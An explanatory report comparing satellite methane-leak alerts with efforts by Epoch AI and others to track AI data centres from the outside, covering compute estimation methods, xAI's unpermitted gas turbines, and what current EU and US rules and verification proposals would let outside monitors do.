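Comparing neighbouring areas can remove some of these difficulties. The Delaware sub-basin, the western part of the Permian, crosses the border between New Mexico and Texas, so producers on both sides drill similar rock and sell into related markets. MethaneSAT's *Project Updates* page describes using the satellite's data to compare mitigation efforts there. EDF reports that producers in New Mexico lose a smaller share of their gas than those in Texas.

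The difference is better evidence that state rules reduced methane than that satellite alerts did, because New Mexico adopted its methane rules in 2021, while satellites observe both sides of the border. MARS is an especially unlikely explanation, since American operators and officials answered only 2% of its alerts in 2025.

Production could also explain part of the difference. If two areas each lose 1,000 tonnes of methane, but one sells 100,000 tonnes of gas and the other 50,000, their loss rates are 1% and 2%. The first area's rate may be lower because it has newer wells that produce more gas, not because it has better equipment or stricter inspectors.

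All of MethaneSAT's data come from after New Mexico changed its rules. To separate the effect of the rules from older differences, researchers would need measurements from before 2021 as well. They could then compare how much each state changed:

effect = (New Mexico after − New Mexico before) − (Texas after − Texas before)

Suppose New Mexico's loss rate fell from 3% to 1.5% while Texas's fell from 4% to 3%. The gap between the states would be 1.5 percentage points, but New Mexico would have improved by only 0.5 points more than Texas. Attributing even those 0.5 points to New Mexico's rules assumes that the two states would have followed the same trend under the same rules, which may be wrong if drilling grew faster in one state.

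Repeated surveys of the Permian that use the same method each time could help show whether satellite alerts are reducing emissions, but a single survey can't show a trend. Cusworth describes one survey, from 2024, in which aircraft mapped all the oil and gas infrastructure in New Mexico's part of the basin, with over 200,000 site visits in three weeks. The team also used TROPOMI to estimate total emissions, which makes it possible to separate super-emitters from the smaller leaks that make up the rest. If satellite alerts were driving an improvement, emissions from super-emitters should fall faster than the rest. Rules requiring leaky equipment to be replaced everywhere would also reduce emissions from the smaller sources.

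### How to measure the effect of an alert

The best test would randomize the timing of alerts. When IMEO confirmed a new source, a computer would randomly choose whether to send the alert immediately or 60 days later. Researchers would then compare the share of usable satellite passes that showed a plume in the two groups during those 60 days. Leaks that end by themselves, rising gas prices and new rules would affect both groups equally, so the difference between the groups would be the effect of the alert.

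Such a trial would need many sources. Suppose 10% of sources without an alert stop emitting permanently within 60 days, compared with 20% of sources with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the trial would need about 200 sources in each group. If alerts raised the share to only 15%, it would need about 680 in each group, which is more sources than MARS alerts countries about in a year. Mistakes about which sources had stopped would increase these numbers.

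One objection is that IMEO would be leaving some large leaks alone on purpose. A source of 1.5 tonnes an hour would release about 2,200 tonnes in 60 days. The expected increase in emissions from withholding an alert is much smaller, since most alerts get no response, but withholding one could be unacceptable where the gas might endanger workers. IMEO could avoid this by alerting everyone at once and randomising the extra effort instead. Its case managers already follow up after a few days, so it could test whether a phone call or direct contact with the site works better than another email. It could also randomise the order in which it expands to coal mines and landfills, if it can't start with all of them at the same time.

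Mateo-Garcia and colleagues support the 46 confirmed cases with images from before and after the repair and with operators' accounts, but they have no comparison group. The test at American well sites that later cut off operators' access to monitoring data and the randomised complaints in China come closer to isolating the effect of information, but neither tested satellite alerts.

IMEO may already have the data for a partial answer. In the IEA's analysis, a plume counts as "actionable" only if a satellite detected it within the last 15 days and analysts can tie it to a facility. If IMEO applies the 15-day limit strictly, no alert will have gone out for some sources because an image arrived or an analyst finished a few days late. Comparing these with similar sources that just made the deadline would show whether the alert made a difference, provided the delays were unrelated to the leaks.

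## What can outsiders see of an AI data centre?

Outsiders can see how large an AI data centre is, when its buildings go up and what cooling and power equipment stands around them. From this they can estimate the site's electrical capacity fairly well and the number of chips less well. They can't see who is using the chips, or what for.

The research organisation Epoch AI runs the main public effort to track AI data centres. By the end of November 2026, it was tracking 99 sites, mostly in the United States, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 GW. With cooling and other overheads, the sites could draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

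Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the project covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide because the world total has to come from estimates of chip sales. Epoch mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and US sites that won't reach about 100 MW, so the remaining compute isn't necessarily hard to find.

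### How Epoch finds a site

Most searches for data centres begin with written sources rather than satellite images. For example, Epoch learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Epoch's analysts then searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

From above, a data hall can look much like a warehouse, so analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

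Free Sentinel-2 images, which methane analysts also use, show cleared land and new roofs, but their 10 m pixels are too coarse for counting cooling fans. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 cm or less, and a recent image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

Much of the remaining information comes from documents such as permits. An air quality permit usually lists the number and size of the backup generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. Permits also reveal planned buildings before construction starts. Local governments differ in what they publish, so Epoch can see further ahead in some places than in others.

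### From cooling equipment to computing rate

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ cooling overhead

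IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in Google's permit implies about 212 MW.

The next steps are:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

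computing rate = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip

Power per chip has to include the chip's share of the power used by the server and network. If Epoch doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers the most likely type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 chip, about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second.

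The table uses Epoch's September 2026 estimate of 946 MW of IT power for Colossus 2 as an example. Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. The cooling figures are illustrative. The ranges reflect Epoch's finding that about 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Step | Assumption | Middle estimate | Range |
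|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | Count of visible units | 1,041 MW | 740 to 1,460 MW |
| IT power | Cooling overhead of 1.1 | 946 MW | 680 to 1,320 MW |
| Number of chips, if older | 1.5 kW each | 630,000 | 450,000 to 880,000 |
| Number of chips, if newer | 2.15 kW each | 440,000 | 310,000 to 620,000 |
| Computing rate, if older | 1 H100-equivalent each | 630,000 H100-equivalents | 450,000 to 880,000 |
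| Computing rate, if newer | 2.53 H100-equivalents each | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 790,000 to 1.6 million |

The same cooling equipment could therefore support from 450,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. A site with newer chips would have fewer of them but do more computing, because each chip is much faster.

Epoch had better information for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. The S-1 lists at least 440,000 newer Nvidia chips in three batches, with about 830 MW of server power. Multiplying that by 1.14, Epoch's standard allowance for other computing equipment, gives 946 MW, or 2.15 kW per chip, so the 1.5 kW assumption doesn't fit this site.

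The 946 MW figure thus appears to come from SpaceX's own disclosure, and the images serve as a check on it. Epoch calculated that the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Both estimates are within about 10% of the disclosed figure, which is good evidence that SpaceX had installed roughly what it described.

Estimates go out of date quickly at this pace of construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first on 6 November, with 1,037 MW. By the end of the month Epoch had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, returning it to first place. Even before that revision, Colossus 2 had more computing capacity than New Carlisle despite having less power, because the two sites use different chips.

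### Checks and corrections

No one has tested Epoch's method the way the desert trial tested methane satellites. In the two cases where Epoch later learned a site's true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases, Epoch had a reference value, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, and the cooling model gave 77% to 118% of that value. But Epoch had adjusted the model using those same cases, so they don't show how well it works on a new site. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the estimate.

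Several independent sources can narrow the range of estimates for a data centre's power capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six estimates based on evidence such as cooling equipment, chips and direct reports of capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW for one building. It realised this was implausible for a building of that size and later found the mistake.

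Errors in chip type are harder to notice, because the power figure can still look right. Epoch AI's public change log, *AI data centers updates*, records a revision on 6 November 2026 to the estimates for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China. Epoch lowered the power estimate slightly, from 199 to 197 MW, but cut the computing rate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. As with Climate TRACE's power plant estimates, the final figure can be wrong even when the first step is accurate.

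Epoch also revises its forecasts. A week earlier, it had cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch publishes these revisions, so users can see how much its figures change, but they can't see errors that Epoch hasn't found.

### Large sites and dispersed ones

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large data centres are discoverable because their cooling equipment is hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, is more cautious. Its report, whose author had worked on Epoch's project, finds that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding an unknown one. Even a very large building may look too generic to identify without other information.

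These views are compatible, since Epoch usually has a lead before it searches. On both views, smaller sites are harder to find. They may occupy ordinary commercial buildings and attract less press coverage. Ten sites of 95 MW have as much power as one of 950 MW, and Epoch acknowledges that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. A monitor that tracked only giant campuses could miss a large part of a company's compute.

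Dispersal also makes it harder to say what counts as one data centre. Epoch usually counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one if they share an operator or chip owner, whether or not a network connects them. An image can't show whether several sites are working together on one task.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute because they reveal little about power use or the number and type of chips. Epoch's later work has weakened the objection about power capacity, but the Wuhu revision suggests that they were right about chip type.

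### Who is using the chips, and for what?

The owner of a data centre often isn't the one using its chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* covers xAI's first data centre in Memphis. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of that site's computing capacity. The building's appearance needn't have changed, and Epoch knew about the new user from the agreement rather than from an image. Many such deals are secret. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers a site in Inner Mongolia, can say only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

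Activity is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* treats one building at a Huawei site as operational partly because coloured blurs in an image suggest that its cooling fans were turning. The blurs are evidence that the building was in use when the image was taken, but they don't show how hard the chips were working. Epoch estimates that average consumption at the sites it tracks is 60–80% of capacity.

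HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can map heat in pixels as small as 3.5 m, and the Federation suggests studying whether such thermal images could reveal activity at data centres. But chips produce heat whether they are training a new model or answering users' questions, and one site can do both at once. The images also wouldn't show which model was running or what it can do. To learn that, an outsider would need records or access from the company, or would have to test the model.

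### The gas turbines in Memphis

The closest parallel to a methane alert involves a data centre's power supply, not its chips. xAI opened Colossus 1 in June 2024, before it could get enough electricity from the grid, and installed gas turbines at the site. The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* reports that xAI ran them without a permit under a 364-day exemption. According to Gas Outlook, the company applied in January 2025 for permits for 15 permanent turbines.

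The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal advocacy group, then obtained aerial photographs with help from the organisation SouthWings. SELC's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* counts 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW, about the same as a gas power plant in nearby Brownsville. SELC argued that a plant of this size needed a federal permit for major pollution sources. In April 2025, SELC and other groups asked the Shelby County Health Department to order xAI to stop using the turbines immediately and to reject its permit application.

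Local officials said that xAI was operating only 15 turbines, according to Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC, 2025). Ordinary photographs couldn't show how many were running, but in April SELC sent up a photographer with a handheld thermal camera (Floodlight, *Inside the reporting*). The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat, which was strong evidence that the officials were wrong.

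xAI did remove turbines. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* attributes the removal to a new substation that supplied 150 MW from the grid. About half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation opened that autumn. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI eventually removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

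The images may well have sped up the removal, but xAI had already applied for only 15 permanent turbines before SELC published anything, and the grid connection gave it another reason to remove the rest. The Federation of American Scientists presents the episode as a success for outside observation and says xAI responded to complaints. The county gave the groups much less than they asked for. A lawyer at SELC told Floodlight, a non-profit news outlet, that they had hoped the health department would step in, but "that never happened" (Floodlight's *A different set of rules*).

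The Federation counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October 2025, fewer than the 15 permitted. Such a count can confirm that a company is within its turbine limit, but not that the turbines' pollution controls work.

### A larger plant across the state line

xAI built the power plant for Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data centre. Epoch suggests that it may have chosen Mississippi for faster approval. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator accepted that the turbines were "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on trailers, and it did not require air permits.

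Floodlight filmed the plant with a thermal drone in January 2026 and reported that xAI was running turbines without permits there too. In April, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse opened an inquiry, a month after writing to the Permian operators. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* cites the earlier thermal images from Memphis and says that the EPA had taken no action.

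In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue over Colossus 1, using the aerial and thermal images as support. On 14 April 2026 it sued over the Southaven plant instead. According to its complaint, the plant had at least 27 turbines a week earlier. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports 59 in July, and Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports 69 in October. The company evidently kept expanding the plant despite the publicity and the lawsuit.

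The Clean Air Act allows private groups to sue polluters, so outside observers can go to court without relying on a regulator. The US Justice Department asked a court to dismiss one such lawsuit over a data centre, arguing that enforcement belonged to the federal government and that the data centre mattered for national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October.

On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports her finding that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan. The finding undercuts the state's reason for not requiring permits, but it didn't stop the turbines. The judge had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction. Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026) reports that on 30 November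 the federal government was seeking permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the case.

In August xAI said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, although this could take at least a year. The state has since let some of the temporary turbines run for five months beyond their 12-month limit because the permanent ones are late. xAI made the promise after the lawsuit, so legal pressure may have contributed, but a growing data centre would have needed a permanent power supply anyway.

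### Checking what companies announce

Elsewhere, outside observers have mostly corrected public claims rather than changed decisions. Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Epoch's satellite image showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch's later timeline supports the correction, putting the site at 239 MW of IT power in January 2026 and 490 MW in April.

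The Federation of American Scientists found a similar gap in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame did not seem close to completion until August. Khazna might have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

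In October 2024 Khazna promised to open the data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it had moved the first phase to December 2026. The images made the original date look unrealistic, though Khazna had abandoned it before the Federation published its analysis.

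## Does the methane record carry over to monitoring AI compute?

The methane record carries over only in part. Outsiders can find a large AI data centre, and usually name its owner, more easily than they can find a methane leak. But a leak is harmful in itself, while the effects of a lawful data centre depend on what people run there. None of the main EU or US rules on AI requires anyone to respond when an outsider reports a site's computing capacity.

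A methane alert leads to a confirmed repair only if five things are true:

1. Outsiders can detect what matters.
2. They can tell whose it is.
3. Someone who can act hears about it.
4. Acting is cheap, or the law compels it.
5. Outsiders can check afterwards that it was done.

### Large sites are easier to find than leaks

A satellite can miss a large methane release because of cloud, or because the operator wasn't venting that day. A data centre takes months to build and then stays where it is, so a monitor that misses it one week can look again the next. There are also fairly few large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Methane researchers put the number of super-emitter sites at a few thousand.

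Satellites also have a kind of detection limit for data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That many chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need a large array of cooling towers. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

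Smaller sites can still matter, because time can make up for a lack of chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × time

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A bill in the US Congress sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The table shows how long a site would need to reach each threshold, assuming for illustration that its chips run at 40% of the H100's peak rate.

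| Size of site | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 145 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 14 days | 145 days |
| 1.475 million H100-equivalents (Colossus 2) | 2.4 hours | 24 hours |

A site too small for satellites to recognise could therefore exceed the EU's training-compute threshold in under five months, and Colossus 2 could exceed it in a few hours. Outsiders can detect that a site has the capacity for a large training run, but they can't detect whether one is taking place.

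### Owners are easier to name than users

Methane monitors often can't tell who runs a site. Chips are easier to trace because so few companies make and buy them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Epoch had linked only 15% of the chips to particular data centres. It later estimated 46% coverage, but by computing capacity rather than number of chips.

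Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is more than twice the number SpaceX disclosed at Colossus 2. The missing chips are probably spread among many small owners, but these figures don't rule out a large hidden cluster.

The owner may also be the wrong company to ask, because customers anywhere can rent the chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

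Data centre owners could start to hide their sites if being found harmed them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a government could bury a data centre or pump its heat into a lake. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners tried to hide them. A site at the upper end of that range would be hard to hide, because it needs about 100 MW of power and many workers would know about it. Owners now disclose a lot in permits and investor documents, but doing so does them little harm today, so it is weak evidence of how they would behave under a limit.

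Data center operators could avoid attention without hiding anything by spreading the same chips over smaller sites. The number of giant campuses could then fall while total compute grew, much as flaring fell in Turkmenistan while some gas operators vented the gas instead.

### Who would receive an alert today?

IMEO can write to a government's methane contact, and CARB can write to an operator it regulates. Someone with evidence about an AI data centre has no equivalent contact. These are the closest rules:

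| Rule | What it asks of companies | What an outsider's report could start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that a model will | The Commission can classify the model itself |
| California's frontier AI law | Report critical safety incidents to the state | The public can report incidents too, but a large data centre isn't one |
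| White House accord | Four voluntary layers of control | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
| US export controls | Sell restricted chips only with a licence | The Commerce Department can investigate and restrict a company |

The EU's rule comes closest to a duty that evidence about compute could trigger. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the two-week deadline for notice and the Commission's power to designate models. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can give notice before training ends because they have to allocate the chips in advance and so already know whether a model will pass the compute threshold.

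Outsiders could use the same fact. If a developer opens a very large cluster and sends no notification for months, the Commission has a reason to ask why. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model qualifies. A monitor would first have to persuade the panel, and the Commission could then decide whether to investigate.

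The size of a site would be weak evidence in such a case, because almost any large data centre could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within weeks. The European Commission says the threshold is under review. If it rises, fewer sites will be large enough to reach it quickly, and size will become more useful evidence.

Outsiders can make even less use of the White House accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an external auditor and give a board committee oversight of the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. An outsider could write to the board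 committee, but the committee has no duty to reply. None of the four commitments concerns the size or location of data centres.

An audit law could give outside evidence a more definite use, because an auditor could compare a company's records with an independent list of its data centres and ask about any that were missing. But it isn't clear whether the federal government or the states will write such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would stop states from adding their own duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive. Lau and colleagues say her version would also require audits where AI systems help build new models.

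Export control is the one area in the table where the law already defines a violation that concerns the chips themselves, but action has been slow even there. Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department didn't restrict sales to Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, weeks after press reports had turned the company into a political scandal. The department says it followed proper procedure. The timing suggests that publicity helped, as it may have in Turkmenistan, but the case also shows that a clear rule and a powerful regulator don't guarantee a quick response.

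### Why a recipient might do nothing

A tonne of methane warms the planet no matter who releases it or why, but whether a data centre causes harm depends on how its chips are used. The same chips can run ordinary business software or train a dangerous model, so an alert about a site's size doesn't identify a problem for the recipient to fix.

However, governments do monitor lawful inputs to other dangerous technologies. Wasil and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses satellite images to check what states have declared and to plan inspections. A nuclear plant is also lawful, but a mismatch between the images and what the state declared is a problem.

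Governments could treat compute the same way by requiring owners to declare every large site and its main users. An undeclared site with 50 MW of cooling would then break the rule, and nobody would have to prove what its chips were doing. None of the rules in the table above requires such a declaration, so an outsider can report only that a building exists.

Financial incentives are a harder obstacle, because repairing a leak often saves gas that the operator can sell, whereas a company that switches off its chips loses the income from them and perhaps its lead over competitors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a state that limits its AI alone could similarly fall behind its rivals.

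The methane cases most like AI compute are those in which emissions came from normal operation. Even operators that cooperated with OGCI were often slow to stop these emissions. Requests to limit compute would probably do no better without a legal duty. But a monitor could start with an easier request, such as asking a site's owner to say who uses it and for what. A state also gives up less by limiting compute if its rivals accept the same limits and each can check the others, which is why most research on verifying compute concerns international agreements.

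### What researchers would leave to satellites

Checking compliance with a limit on AI training is even harder than checking that an intermittent leak has been repaired, because the evidence is inside the chips. The main proposals since 2024 therefore use satellites only for a narrow task and rely on other methods for the rest.

| Method | What it could establish | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That a large undeclared site may exist | No permission from the country concerned |
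| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has, and which kind | Consent from the government or owner |
| Chip records and attached sensors | What the chips ran, and for how long | Secure chips or devices that developers haven't finished |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation, including its purpose | Staff who know about it and feel safe to speak |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellites and five include whistleblower protection. Some of the proposed limits are far below anything recognisable in satellite images, including one draft treaty that would start monitoring at 16 H100 chips.

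Baker and colleagues go further and leave satellites out of their main methods. Their working paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The paper lists satellite images only among the "less robust" supplements, mainly as a way to choose sites for inspection.

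Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips constantly for 90 days, which gives 21.6 million chip-hours, but the owner declares jobs that used only 16 million. An inspector who has counted the chips and measured their power use can ask about the missing 5.6 million. An outsider who estimates the number of chips from cooling equipment could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, the margin Epoch gives for its power estimates. The outsider's range would be 15.4 to 30.2 million chip-hours, which includes the declared 16 million, so the false declaration would look acceptable.

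Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their activity to detect an unauthorised training run. Those logs would have to withstand tampering by a government that controls the building and perhaps the chip's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress.

People are the most readily available source of information. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that whistleblower programmes and interviews would each take less than a year to set up. They suggest guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and holding interviews in neutral places. Rewards can also help. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who received $83 million in awards after their information led to a $415 million settlement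 with the bank Merrill Lynch in 2016. But a small, loyal team might never produce a whistleblower, and a state can punish people more severely than a bank can.

Almost all of this work assumes that governments or a treaty body would do the checking. Baker and colleagues see a case for third parties, because a country may trust them not to steal its secrets. But third parties lack a major state's intelligence services. Non-state monitors have still contributed in the nuclear field. Wasil and colleagues mention the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur test site.

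Outside evidence is much more useful if somebody can use it to demand an inspection. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let any member request an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. Members would also promise not to interfere with other countries' satellites, as in arms-control treaties. The draft cites the IAEA's demand for a special inspection in North Korea, which the agency made after receiving outside intelligence. North Korea refused, so the right to request an inspection doesn't guarantee access. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after a monitor finds a violation, the stage at which most UN methane alerts fail.

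### Design lessons from methane

Nobody has run an alert system for AI compute, so any lesson drawn for it from methane is an inference. The methane evidence also varies in strength.

The best-supported lesson is to name a recipient for outside evidence. UN alerts got far more answers in countries with a methane contact, although the United States probably accounts for much of that gap. CARB's emails to operators were answered even more often. The European Commission already has an email address for developers that need to notify it about a model. It could set up another for outside evidence and publish the name of the office that has to answer.

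The case for a deadline is weaker. EPA's deadlines have never applied to a real alert, and Californian operators usually inspected quickly without a deadline. A deadline is most likely to help with owners who would otherwise ignore the message. Owners should get a short deadline to explain a site and a longer one to change anything there, since even willing methane operators sometimes had to install new equipment first.

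A public log of replies would at least show whether the system works. Most recipients still don't answer IMEO's alerts despite its log, so a compute log would probably need to be read by a regulator with power over the owners. The log should count sites, alerts, replies and confirmed changes separately from the start, to avoid UNEP's problem with changing units. It could leave out details that would help a thief or saboteur.

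Satellites have to observe a site repeatedly to catch intermittent methane leaks, but buildings change slowly, so an image every month or two would probably be enough to follow construction. To check a limit on what the chips do, a monitor would need repeated access to records or staff rather than images.

The loss of MethaneSAT shows the danger of relying on one instrument. Public tracking of AI data centres has a similar weakness because Epoch runs the main effort. A second group with its own funders could keep the record going if Epoch stopped. It could also catch mistakes, provided it made its own estimates. In the desert methane test, two teams using the same satellite's images reached very different results.

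Finally, a legal duty should be able to survive a change of government. The US methane rules support this lesson well, because EPA postponed its programme before any operator received a notice, while California carried on under its own law. AI rules have already proved just as fragile. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill to require incident reports within 15 days failed after the White House called it "unfixable".

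State law alone is therefore not reliable protection. A federal statute would be harder to undo than an agency rule, and the Democrats' new majorities in Congress may make one more likely, although the president can veto it. Federal and state duties that don't depend on each other would offer more protection, as would a right for private groups to sue, like the one the NAACP is using against xAI's turbines.
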